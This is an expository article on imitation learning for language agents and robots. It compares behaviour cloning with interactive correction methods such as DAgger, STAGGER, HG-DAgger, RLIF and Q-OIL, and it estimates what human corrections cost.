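# Deciding When to Spend Human Corrections in Training Language Agents

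## Why must an agent be corrected in situations it reaches by itself?

Imitation learning trains a machine to act from examples of what an expert did. It suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can score. For example, most people can pick up an object easily, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards only good grasps. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace its use in driving back to ALVINN, a small neural network from the late 1980s that learned to pick steering angles from camera images. More recently, developers have applied it to language agents, which are large language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as those that search a code base, edit a file or run tests.

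A policy is any rule that turns a situation into an action, and the learner is the policy being trained. The expert is whoever supplies the correct actions. In robotics the expert is often a person, but in most experiments with language agents it is a stronger language model, called the teacher model. This difference matters when considering the effort and expense of corrections, because a teacher model does not get tired as a person does.

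Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. An expert performs the task many times, and researchers record each state and the action the expert took in it. They then use supervised learning to train the learner to predict the action from the state. For language agents, this means fine-tuning on transcripts of expert runs. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the task description plus every action and every reply from the environment so far. One action (some reasoning and a tool call or message) and the reply to it make a turn. The learner's eleventh action therefore depends on the task description and all ten previous turns.

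### One wrong file

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. When a user gives the program a list of files to ignore, it checks them anyway. The bug is in config.py, which accepts only a string when it should also accept a list. An expert searches the code for the word "ignore", opens config.py, reproduces the error with a short script, edits the file and runs the tests. A learner trained to imitate a few thousand expert runs like this one opens linter.py instead.

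The slip by itself wastes one turn. But the next action now depends on a history with a wrong file in it, and the demonstrations contain few or no such histories because the expert went to the right file. The learner should drop linter.py and try config.py, but it has few or no examples of that kind of recovery. Its next action is therefore less reliable than the last, and if that action is also wrong, the history will differ even more from the demonstrations.

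The bug is real, and *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a run in which a learner with 32 billion parameters tried to fix it. The learner opened config.py within its first few turns and moved on. It then paged through cli.py, linter.py and config.py about fifty lines at a time, returned to linter.py and then config.py, and was still reading after 29 turns. A teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then took over, read the rest of config.py, identified the two places that needed changing and fixed the bug. By the time the teacher took over, the faulty lines had appeared in the learner's history more than once, so lack of access to the right file was evidently not the problem.

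Covariate shift is the gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner visits when it acts. Lauffer and colleagues measured it in coding agents and found that it widens during a run. The gap is likely to persist in language agents because an agent's state is its history. A car that drifts can return to a familiar state by steering back to the middle of the lane, but a coding agent that finds its way back to config.py still has the wrong turns in its history.

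More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much with this. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) had a person steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart and trained a model to imitate the steering. The model did not improve as they added laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and it could not learn from them how to recover from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the imitating player got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from well away, so the data had no examples of standing right next to one.

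In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a small drone to fly through a forest using data from a human pilot, and the data had the same gap. The pilot steered round trees early. The learner was less exact, so it ended up heading for trees at closer range than the pilot ever had, and its training data had no examples of the hard turn it then needed.

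### How much a mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned learner's errors can compound with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of turns in a run, and give each turn a loss between 0 (fine) and 1 (wasted). Let ε be the learner's error rate, the probability that it departs from the expert's action, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

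*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition using a learner that errs with probability ε at each of T steps. Its first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it cannot recover after that error, it wastes the remaining T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself. Summed over all t, the expected number of wasted steps is at most about T²ε, and never more than T.

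Suppose T = 50 and ε = 0.01, so the learner agrees with the expert 99 times in 100. The bound is then 50² × 0.01 = 25 wasted turns, half the run. The sum just described is smaller, about 11, because it spreads the errors evenly and a late error wastes few turns. Reaching the full 25 requires all the errors to come at the start. For example, a learner could have an even chance of a mistake on the first turn and agree perfectly with the expert afterwards, which still gives an average error rate of 0.01 over 50 turns. If that one mistake is fatal, half of all runs are wasted entirely. The worst case for cloning therefore resembles the coding agent's, in which the agent makes one wrong choice early and cannot recover.

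### DAgger

To fix this, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the learner make its mistakes during training and having the expert say what it should have done in each state it reaches. They called the algorithm DAgger, for dataset aggregation.

1. The expert performs the task, and the researchers train a first learner on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. In each later round i, a mixture of expert and learner performs the task. At every step the system executes the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's with probability 1 − β_i. In symbols, the mixture is π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i, where π* is the expert and π̂_i the current learner.
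3. The expert labels every visited state with the action he or she would have taken there, no matter whose action the system executed.
4. The researchers add these labels to the data from all earlier rounds and retrain the learner on the whole collection.
5. After the last round they keep whichever learner did best on validation.

In the coding example, the learner opens linter.py, the expert reads the history and writes down "open config.py", and the run continues with the learner's own next action. By the next round, the training data include a history in which the learner opened the wrong file, along with the action that corrects the mistake.

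The weight β_i starts at 1 and must shrink towards 0, so that the states come increasingly from the learner. The simplest version drops it to 0 after the first round. A slower decline can help a little when early learners are very bad. In the Mario test, they got stuck at the same obstacle and filled the data with near-copies of one state. Halving β_i, the planner's share, every round brought Mario to an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 for the simplest version.

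The kart results are the cleanest evidence with a human expert. Ross and colleagues collected one lap of about 1,000 labelled states in each of 20 rounds. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did, while cloning did not improve with similar amounts of data. When the drone flew an indoor course of artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds.

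The guarantee also improves. Suppose a learner has error rate ε on the states it visits itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the loss over the rest of the run if the expert acts from then on. The learner's extra loss is then at most uTε. If opening the wrong file sets an expert back by two turns, u = 2, and with T and ε as before the bound is 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1 wasted turn, compared with 25 for cloning.

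These are bounds, not predictions, and the comparison favors DAgger in several ways. One ε is measured on the expert's states and the other on the learner's messier ones, and a learner may not match the expert equally well on both. DAgger's theorem also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and its bound includes an additive constant that could easily be much larger than the figure of 1. Finally, u can be large. If the agent deletes the only copy of something it needs, no expert can recover the run, so u is close to T and uTε is back to about 25.

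The figure of 25 for cloning may be far too pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language-model fine-tuning normally uses. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the learner's model class is rich enough to contain the expert's policy, and one set of parameters serves every step, then for a given number of demonstrations the gap between the cloned agent and the expert grows only in proportion to T. No interactive method can do better without further assumptions. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap in normalised reward did not widen as the task got longer.

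How far this result applies to training agents depends on its assumptions. A small model may well be unable to represent the far larger one it copies, and people do not do the same thing every time. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. They also expect interactive methods to have real advantages in practice that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture. The comparison also depends on what one counts. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, prove that interactive labels can beat cloning per labelled state when mistakes are easy to recover from. The case for correcting a learner in the states it visits therefore rests less on the T² bound than on the examples of the kart, the drone and the 29 turns of rereading, which show directly what the demonstrations left out.

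### Too many labels for a person

DAgger requires a label for every state the learner visits. Zhang and Cho note that labeling all the states collected over successive rounds "easily exhausts a human operator". Most of these labels repeat the action the learner would have taken anyway, as 99 in 100 do when its error rate is 0.01.

A teacher model makes this much labelling practical. Li and colleagues ran DAgger on coding agents for five rounds of 512 runs each, with a teacher model labelling every turn. The learners' runs typically ended within about 40 turns. If the average run lasted only 20, the teacher model supplied more than 51,000 labels. At one minute per label, which is quick for someone who must first read the transcript, a person would need over 850 hours.

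People are also worse at labelling the right action than at taking it. In DAgger's pure form, the pilot moves a joystick that doesn't control the drone, and Ross and colleagues found that without feedback the pilot often turned too hard. They drew a line on the video showing where the current command would send the drone, and replayed the footage at a third of real speed for labelling. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, make the general point that people rely on feedback from the system they are controlling. When control passes back and forth between human and machine, the human notices a lag and starts to adapt to it, and the labels get worse. A coding agent can wait for its expert, so reaction time should matter less there, but the expert still has to read the agent's work.

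The obvious requirement to relax is that every state gets a label. A correction is an action, or a short run of actions, that the expert gives at a visited state for use as training data. If the expert also acts in the environment in the learner's place, for one or more steps, the correction is a takeover. The gate is the rule that decides at each step whether to call on the expert. Kelly and colleagues use "gating function" for whatever decides whose action the system executes. In DAgger this is a weighted coin toss, and the expert labels the state whichever way the coin lands. Later methods mostly use one rule to decide both whose action is executed and whether the expert labels the state, so the expert has nothing to do while the gate is closed.

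Closing the gate saves the expert labour but reduces coverage, which is the share of the learner's mistakes at visited states that the expert corrects. If the learner makes ten mistakes and the expert corrects four, coverage is 40 per cent. DAgger has full coverage by design, and at ε = 0.01 it uses about a hundred labels for each mistake it catches. A perfect gate would use only one, but someone would first have to find the mistake, which can be most of the expert's work.

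Deciding when to correct an agent is an allocation problem because the agent visits far more states than a human can attend to. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes the central challenge as controlling when interventions happen and how long they last, so that the learner improves and the burden on the human stays bearable. That burden includes switching attention as well as the time spent acting.

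Roboticists have used three kinds of scheme to decide when a person should step in. In human-gated schemes, such as Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger, the person watches the learner and takes control when they see it enter an unsafe state. In learner-gated schemes, the learner's own measurements trigger the request for help. In Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger, for example, a second network predicts when the learner is about to depart from the expert. Budgeted schemes start from the time the person can spare. In ThriftyDAgger, the person chooses the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help, and the algorithm sets its thresholds for novelty and risk to match.

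## What does one correction cost, and when does it save labels over demonstrations?

In their ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues give a formula for the burden that a run places on the human, counting both the switching and the acting:

B = C × (L + I).

C is the expected number of times that control passes from the robot to the human. L is the total delay from each handover and return, measured in steps, where one step is the time one action takes. I is the average number of actions the human takes before handing control back. If a robot calls for help three times in a run, and each call brings a delay of ten steps and five human actions, the burden is 3 × (10 + 5) = 45 steps.

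Handing control to a human can easily take longer than the help itself. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger* that a supervisor has to break off other work, take control of the robot and understand the situation before helping. They compare ten takeovers of two actions each with two takeovers of ten actions each. Both come to 20 actions, but if every takeover also brings a delay of ten steps, the ten short ones take 120 steps in total and the two long ones take 40.

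The formula has no term for watching, which human-gated schemes require throughout the run. Someone who watches 1,000 steps and takes over once for five actions has a burden of L + 5, the same as someone who did other work until the robot signaled for help. The formula also ignores fatigue, so the fiftieth takeover of the day counts the same as the first. And every human action counts as one step, however hard it was to choose. That omission is especially serious for corrections because, as both papers acknowledge, the right action is hard to judge in situations the person would never have got into.

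### Reading the history

For a language agent, most of L is reading. A robot's supervisor can often see what is wrong by looking at the scene, but an expert correcting a coding agent has to read its searches, the files it opened and the test output before judging the next action. The delay is therefore no longer constant, and it grows with the turn at which the expert steps in.

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert takes 0.2 minutes to read a turn and 1 minute to judge one. These figures are probably low, since 12 seconds a turn is skimming speed. A single label at turn 20 then takes 20 × 0.2 + 1 = 5 minutes, four of them spent reading. Five labels within one 40-turn run take 40 × 0.2 + 5 × 1 = 13 minutes, or 2.6 minutes each, because the expert reads the run only once.

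A demonstration takes little expert time by this measure. The expert also reads each reply once and chooses an action each turn, so if each choice takes the same minute, a 40-turn demonstration takes 48 minutes.

| What the expert does | Minutes | Labels | Minutes per label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels turn 20 of one run | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Labels five turns of a 40-turn run | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Labels every turn of a 40-turn run | 48 | 40 | 1.2 |
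| Demonstrates the task in 40 turns | 48 | 40 | 1.2 |

Five labels from one run take less time, but they cover fewer kinds of mistakes. If the agent opens linter.py at turn 3 and is still looking in the wrong place at turns 11, 19, 27 and 35, the expert will write much the same correction five times, and the agent's mistakes on other bugs will get no labels. Five labels from five runs would take 25 minutes and would probably catch several different mistakes.

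A correction at a visited state can cost about four times as much as a demonstrated action. Whether it is worth the extra cost depends on how much more the learner gains from it, and theorists have reached seemingly opposite answers to that question.

### Counting in runs

Foster and colleagues count annotated runs, so one demonstration counts the same as one run in which the learner acts and the expert labels every turn. Their result that interaction cannot beat cloning in general holds when annotation is counted this way.

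The reason cloning does so well is easiest to see when the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic, meaning that each always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose there are M candidates, including the expert's own policy, and training keeps one that agrees with every demonstration. If a candidate departs from the expert at some point in more than a share x of runs, the chance that it agrees with all n demonstrations is at most (1 − x)^n. So, with probability 1 − δ, every candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations departs from the expert in at most a share log(M/δ)/n of runs. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, that share is 1.7 per cent, whether the runs last 10 turns or 1,000.

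The learner does what the expert would have done until its first departure, so the fraction of runs with a departure is the same whether we count the learner's runs or the expert's. A run with a departure can lose at most R, the largest total loss possible in a run. The gap between learner and expert is therefore at most R × log(M/δ)/n. The general theorem, which also covers learners that choose actions at random, gives a bound of the same form with larger constants, 8R × log(2M/δ)/n.

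If every wasted turn counts as a loss of 1, then R = T, which gives the linear growth in T described earlier. If only the final result counts, as when a bug fix passes or fails its tests, then R = 1 and the bound does not depend on T. The older analysis bounded the error rate per turn and multiplied it by RT, so its bound was about T times larger.

The proof that interaction cannot improve on this uses a tiny task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where a run stays in whichever state it starts in. Suppose one of the states comes up in about one run in n. Then n runs may well miss it, and a learner that has never seen it can waste all T turns whenever it starts there, for an average loss of roughly T/n. Labeling every turn of the learner's own runs does not help, because the expert gives the same answer T times. The loss occurs even though mistakes are easy to recover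 from, since each wrong action wastes only one turn.

Foster and colleagues also construct tasks in which the advantage of interaction can be made arbitrarily large. In one, the expert's first move is so complicated that cloning it takes a huge number of demonstrations, but a simple second move corrects any first move. DAgger needs only a handful of runs there because it can ignore the first move and learn the second. In another, a state that the expert never visits reveals which policy the expert is following. A learner that deliberately visits that state can identify the policy almost immediately, but DAgger doesn't seek it out. The paper calls these examples somewhat contrived, but the first resembles debugging, because people start looking for a bug in many different ways and the sensible next step after a bad start is often clear.

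### Small learners and careless experts

If the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, even the best candidate makes some errors on the expert's states. The guarantee for cloning by counting errors then includes that leftover error multiplied by RT, and in the worst case the loss is that large. Foster and colleagues saw something related in a task where a model has to close a string of brackets in the right order. The gap widened as the strings got longer, which they attribute to the expert's policy becoming more complex. The same may well happen as coding tasks get longer.

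*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Foster co-authored, studies what interaction can do for a learner that is too small to copy the expert exactly. Experts make many arbitrary choices. For example, one programmer searches for a keyword first and another lists the files, and both find the bug. A cloned learner has to reproduce these habits, but it would be enough to know the value of each action, which is the total reward to expect if the learner takes that action and the expert does the rest. The paper's algorithm, OVI, queries the expert along the learner's own runs and needs only a model that can represent these values, which is not sufficient for any method that learns from demonstrations alone.

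OVI did better than both cloning and DAgger in simulated control tasks, where the offline methods had ten demonstrations and the interactive ones had ten rounds of labelled runs. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's. But Viano and colleagues find that the benefit comes from combining interaction with value estimates. For a language agent, DAgger amounts to fine-tuning a small model on corrections. This doesn't use value estimates, so their guarantee doesn't apply to it.

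Careless mistakes by the expert are a different problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supposes that on each turn the expert slips with probability η and takes an action from some noise distribution. The learner has to match what the expert would achieve without slips. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows with the number of turns, T, like (1 − η)^−(T + 2). For 40 turns, this factor is about 9 if the expert slips 5 per cent of the time, and nearly 12,000 at 20 per cent. The number of labelled runs an interactive learner needs does not grow with T if the expert is deterministic apart from slips, the noise is not too heavy and no single wrong action is too common.

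If a demonstrator slips on 20 per cent of turns, only about one 40-turn demonstration in 7,500 contains no slip. The recordings therefore contain hardly any examples of the late situations a careful expert would reach. A learner that acts for itself can reach those situations and ask for a label there, and the label is still informative if it is right four times in five.

The experiments used models as teachers. One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the steps. With a clean teacher, students learned fastest by cloning. Sriraman and colleagues then corrupted the teacher with probability 0.2 at each token, and corrupted everything after the first error. Students trained by cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million queries. Standard on-policy distillation, in which a student trains on its own outputs while the teacher scores each token, also taught the student nothing.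 Students reached perfect accuracy with a variant in which they always took their most probable action during training. Interaction was therefore not enough, and how the learner acted while collecting labels also mattered.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to people. The exponential growth is a worst case, and the corrupted teacher never recovered from an error. A programmer who opens the wrong file usually notices and goes back, and the demonstration then includes a useful example of recovery.

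### Counting in labels

Li and Zhang keep the assumption that the expert is deterministic and that the learner can represent the expert's policy, but they count single labelled states. Their algorithm is called STAGGER, for state-wise DAgger, and it asks the expert one question per run:

1. The current learner performs the task from start to finish.
2. The algorithm picks one of the visited states at random, each with the same chance.
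3. The expert gives the right action for that state.
4. The learner updates on this label at once, and the next run begins.

Training on N labels produces N successive learners. The final policy picks one of them at random at the start of each run and uses it for the whole run.

The guarantee depends on the recovery cost μ, which is the u of DAgger's original bound: the most that one mistake can cost an expert who acts from then on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between STAGGER's final policy and the expert is at most

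μT × (log M + 2 log(1/δ)) / N.

In the proof, the learner starts with a weight of 1/M on each of the M candidate policies and acts according to the weighted mixture. After each label, it multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the expert's action. The expert's policy is among the candidates and always gives that action probability 1, so its weight stays at 1/M and the total weight never falls below 1/M. Each label also multiplies the total weight by the probability the mixture gave to the expert's action, so the negative logs of these probabilities sum to at most log M, however many labels there are. The average chance of a mistake at a randomly chosen visited state is therefore at most roughly log M / N. A run has T states and each mistake worsens the result by at most μ, which gives the bound.

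To compare this with cloning, let q be the price of one interactive label divided by the price of one demonstrated action. The money for N interactive labels buys qN demonstrated actions, or qN/T whole demonstrations, for which the cloning bound gives a gap of about RT × log M / (qN). Up to constants, interaction has the better guarantee when q is well below R/μ. For example, if a run can waste 40 turns and any single mistake sets the expert back by two, R/μ is 20, and interactive labels are worth buying at up to roughly 20 times the price of demonstrated actions.

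Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots that learn to walk or run, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. When interactive and demonstration labels cost the same, STAGGER generally did better than cloning, and on several of the robots it matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels. The savings were smaller on the two easier robots. On one of the harder ones, interaction still seemed worthwhile when an interactive label cost three times as much as a demonstration label.

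The comparison is slightly unfair to cloning. Cloning received its labels in order along consecutive demonstrations, so 1,200 labels covered barely more than one full-length run, while STAGGER's 1,200 labels came from 1,200 different runs. Some of STAGGER's advantage may come from this variety rather than from the learner visiting the states itself. The experts were also trained networks, so Li and Zhang chose q rather than measuring it. They also treat the learner's runs as free.

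### Demonstrations first, then corrections

STAGGER's first labels are less useful because an untrained learner goes wrong almost immediately and ends up in situations that a half-competent learner would never be in. Warm-STAGGER, the hybrid version, begins with demonstrations, keeps only the candidates that agree with all of them, and then collects single labels as before. Li and Zhang prove that it is never much worse than using either kind of data alone, and they describe a task in which it is far better than both.

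In that task a car drives along a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally it drifts onto a safe slope, and the expert steers it back. A wrong action on the slope takes the car to a rest area. The expert never goes there, and a learner that doesn't know the way out stays for the rest of the run. Cloning's demonstrations cover the edge and the slope but never the rest area. A learner trained with STAGGER alone keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much about anything else. Warm-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and needs only a few labels for the rest area.

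In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, cloning still did poorly even when its demonstrations covered 80 per cent of the slope. Starting from 800 demonstrated actions made Warm-STAGGER much more efficient than either method alone, but 200 were too few because the learner still had to explore the edge. A coding agent that has spent ten turns in the wrong file is in something like the rest area. Demonstrations take less human effort to teach it the normal course of a bug fix, and corrections are better kept for situations the expert does not get into.

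On the four simulated robots, Li and Zhang spent an eighth, a quarter or half of the budget on demonstrations. When an interactive label cost twice as much as a demonstrated action, the hybrid with a suitable share of demonstrations beat both cloning and STAGGER.

### The dearest kind of label

The two theories agree once the unit of cost is clear. In the two-state task, all T labels from a run answer the same question. If the price is per run, the repeated labels add no cost, so an interactive method can't save anything. If the price is per label, cloning requires paying for T labels to get one answer, while STAGGER requires paying for only one.

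A person who corrects a language agent spends time both reading the run's history and giving the label, so neither of the costs above applies. STAGGER takes only one label from each run, so every label requires reading a new history. With the illustrative figures, a label at a random turn of a 40-turn run takes 5.1 minutes on average, compared with 1.2 for a demonstrated action. That makes q a little over 4, which is higher than the ratios in the robot experiments.

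With R/μ = 20, interaction would still have the better guarantee. But R/μ may be much smaller for a coding agent. If only passing the tests counts, then R = 1 and μ is the largest drop in the expert's chance of success that one action can cause. If that drop is 0.05, the ratio is 20, but if it is 0.5, the ratio is 2, and at q = 4 demonstrations have the better guarantee. An agent that can submit unfinished work at any turn can fail the whole run with one action, so strictly speaking μ = R and the ratio is 1. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the real loss depends on the mistakes the learner makes, not on the worst one available. Still, the theorem alone is not enough to decide between interaction and demonstrations for agents that can always take an irreversible action.

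An obvious way to save time is to take several labels from each run. In thirteen minutes, a person can give either five labels on one 40-turn run or 2.6 labels at turn 20 of separate runs, so the five are better if they teach the learner more than the 2.6 would. Li and Zhang provide some evidence on this. When the expert labelled every state of each run, two of the robots learned much more slowly per label than with STAGGER, because early learners went astray and the expert had to label the rest of the run anyway. The difference was smaller for the two robots whose simulator stops a run once the robot has failed, and there was almost none in the cliff task. Li and Zhang suggest a compromise of about 50 labels per run, which gave comparable results in their earlier work.

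In a run of 1,000 steps, 50 labels are 20 steps apart on average. Five labels in a 40-turn run are only eight turns apart, and each later state contains all the earlier ones, so these labels are likely to overlap more. Labelling only early turns reduces the reading but leaves late mistakes uncorrected. With the same figures, a label takes 2 minutes at turn 5 and 9 minutes at turn 40. An expert who has read all 40 turns has probably noticed some of the agent's mistakes, and can put the five labels there instead of at random.

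## What happens when the human decides when to step in?

The standard human-gated scheme is HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2018. Once the human takes over, they keep control until they choose to hand it back, and only their actions during that time become training data.

Let P be the set of states the human considers safe. The gate g(x) is 0 when the state x is in P and 1 otherwise, and the system executes

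g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o),

where π_H is the human, π_N is the learner and o is what the learner observes of the state. Nobody has to write P down, because it exists only in the human's judgement. The human also sees x where the learner sees only o, so the gate can open for reasons the learner has no way to detect.

Otherwise HG-DAgger trains as DAgger does. Kelly and colleagues tested it on steering past stationary cars on a two-lane road, with a human driver as the expert. Every method started from a learner cloned on 10,000 labels and then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds as the human's share of control shrank. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned learner left the road six times and hit one obstacle in about a kilometre. Over a similar distance,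 the DAgger learner left the road once and hit one obstacle, while the HG-DAgger learner did neither. These distances are very short, and Kelly and colleagues treat the results only as a sign that the method deserves more testing.

They also used the timing of the takeovers to set a danger threshold. The learner was an ensemble of networks, and at each takeover they recorded how much the networks disagreed about the next action. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained learner collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from states with disagreement above the threshold as from states below it.

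### Evidence about the steps before a takeover

HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argue that this wastes information, because a takeover suggests that the preceding actions were bad and the lack of one suggests that they were good enough. In their method the learner gives each action a cost Q(s, a) and takes the cheapest. Training then combines three penalties, where B is a fixed threshold:

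- max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for learner actions that the expert let pass, which pushes their cost below B;
- max(0, B − Q(s, a)) for the learner's last few actions before a takeover, which pushes their cost above B;
- the sum over all alternatives a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) for the expert's own actions, which makes them the cheapest choice.

Without the two penalties that involve B, this is HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues prove that a learner trained only on recoveries can be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery.

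They tested this with a human expert and a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner. HG-DAgger needed fewer expert actions to stop colliding, 223 compared with 311 for the new method, but its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier. Its data consisted largely of the expert swerving away from walls, so it learned to weave. Cloning still hit things after 24 full demonstrations. In simulation, where a program played the expert, the new method needed the fewest expert actions. An expert that stepped in too readily kept the learner out of the states it needed to learn from, while a lenient one hardly corrected it at all.

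Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, keep the learner's steps for another reason. If training uses only the human's segments, the learner's behaviour can change so much that it starts making new mistakes elsewhere. They therefore clone both kinds of step but give the human's more weight:

loss = average error on human steps + average error on learner steps.

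If the data contain 900 learner steps and 100 human steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a learner step. The reasoning is that people tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of actions works.

People supervised a simulated robot arm over the internet and steered it with a smartphone when they took over. One person supervised a threading task and three supervised a coffee-making task. All the methods that added data used about the same number of human actions.

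| Training | Threading, success % | Coffee, success % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial 30 demonstrations | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| All steps, unweighted | 74.7 | – |
| All steps, human steps weighted | 87.3 | 87.5 |

On the threading task, takeovers were no better than ordinary demonstrations until the loss gave them extra weight. The loss seems to matter more than which policy people were supervising. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied the weighted loss to the coffee task data collected with HG-DAgger, success was still 85.6 per cent.

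*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) uses intervention-based weights for a robot that is already working. Its system, Sirius, keeps retraining and redeploying the policy while a person stands by to take over.

### The takeover as a penalty

These methods all copy the human's actions, so they assume that the actions are good. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver was right to step in, but the car should learn to avoid the situation instead of learning to slam on the brakes.

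RLIF therefore uses the takeover as a reward signal. The learner's last action before a takeover earns −1, and its other actions earn 0. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest total reward, discounting later rewards slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an action that makes a takeover inevitable ten steps later has a value of −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90. The car can learn to slow down early even though the driver never demonstrated doing so.

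In the benchmark tests, trained networks served as the expert. Luo and colleagues used an expert that scored about 20 on a simulated walking task, where a strong reference policy scores 100. HG-DAgger reached 12 and RLIF reached 103. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF reached only 19, so nearly all the useful information came from when the expert took over.

The simulated experts, however, were far better at judging when to step in than at doing the task. A separate value function compared the expert's action with the learner's, and when the expert's was rated better by some margin, the expert stepped in 95 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues found that results got worse as this value function became less accurate. They also had a person supervise a real robot arm on two tasks. The arm learned to insert a peg every time after six rounds, or 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth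 95 per cent of the time after seven rounds.

### When people take over, and how well

How well this works depends on what people do. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people with remote-control experience supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks. They controlled the arms for roughly 40,000 of about 200,000 steps. To judge their actions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and a value function that estimates how close any state is to success.

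People took over when progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, rather than in response to single bad actions. By the reference's estimate, the learner's action was about as good at the moments of takeover as at other times. A rule that predicts a takeover when estimated value has dropped enough over nine steps found 61 per cent of the interventions, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5 per cent of the first rule's alarms were right, so much of the human timing remains unexplained. RLIF's benchmark experts followed the less accurate kind of rule, based on the current action.

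The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues score an action by dividing the number of steps to the goal after taking it by the number after the best available action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers averaged 3.16. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the human stepped in. The ranking is more believable than the exact ratios, because one clumsy action seldom triples the time to the goal and the reference is a trained network. The corrections still helped on balance, since the human's action was better than the one the learner would have taken in 52 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the participant.

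By the end of training, a learner would also often have chosen a different action from the one the human took in the same state, and the reference policy rated the learner's choice at least as highly. The learner and the human each succeeded in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. If so, a learner that copies every correction has to mix two strategies. The reference policies and the learners both came from reinforcement learning, so the comparison may somewhat favour the learners' actions.

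### Learning from clumsy corrections

Q-OIL, the method in the same paper, treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. It gives human steps a small bonus b on top of the reward for completing the task. A naive version would encourage the learner to repeat the mistakes that led the human to take over, because reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier actions.

To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two critics, which are networks that estimate the future reward of an action. One sees only the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, is trained towards

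r + b · 1[human acted] + γ Q_task(s′, a′),

where r is the task reward, γ is the discount factor and Q_task is the first critic's estimate for the next step. The bonus therefore counts at the step where the human acted and goes no further back. The policy also clones the human's actions, but with a low weight. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rates, HG-DAgger did moderately well, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. This reverses RLIF's benchmark results, although RLIF was designed for tasks without a success signal and Q-OIL needs one. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL completed half of 30 attempts and the strongest baseline completed none. HG-DAgger, which learns by copying, was competitive when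 the simulated experts never failed.

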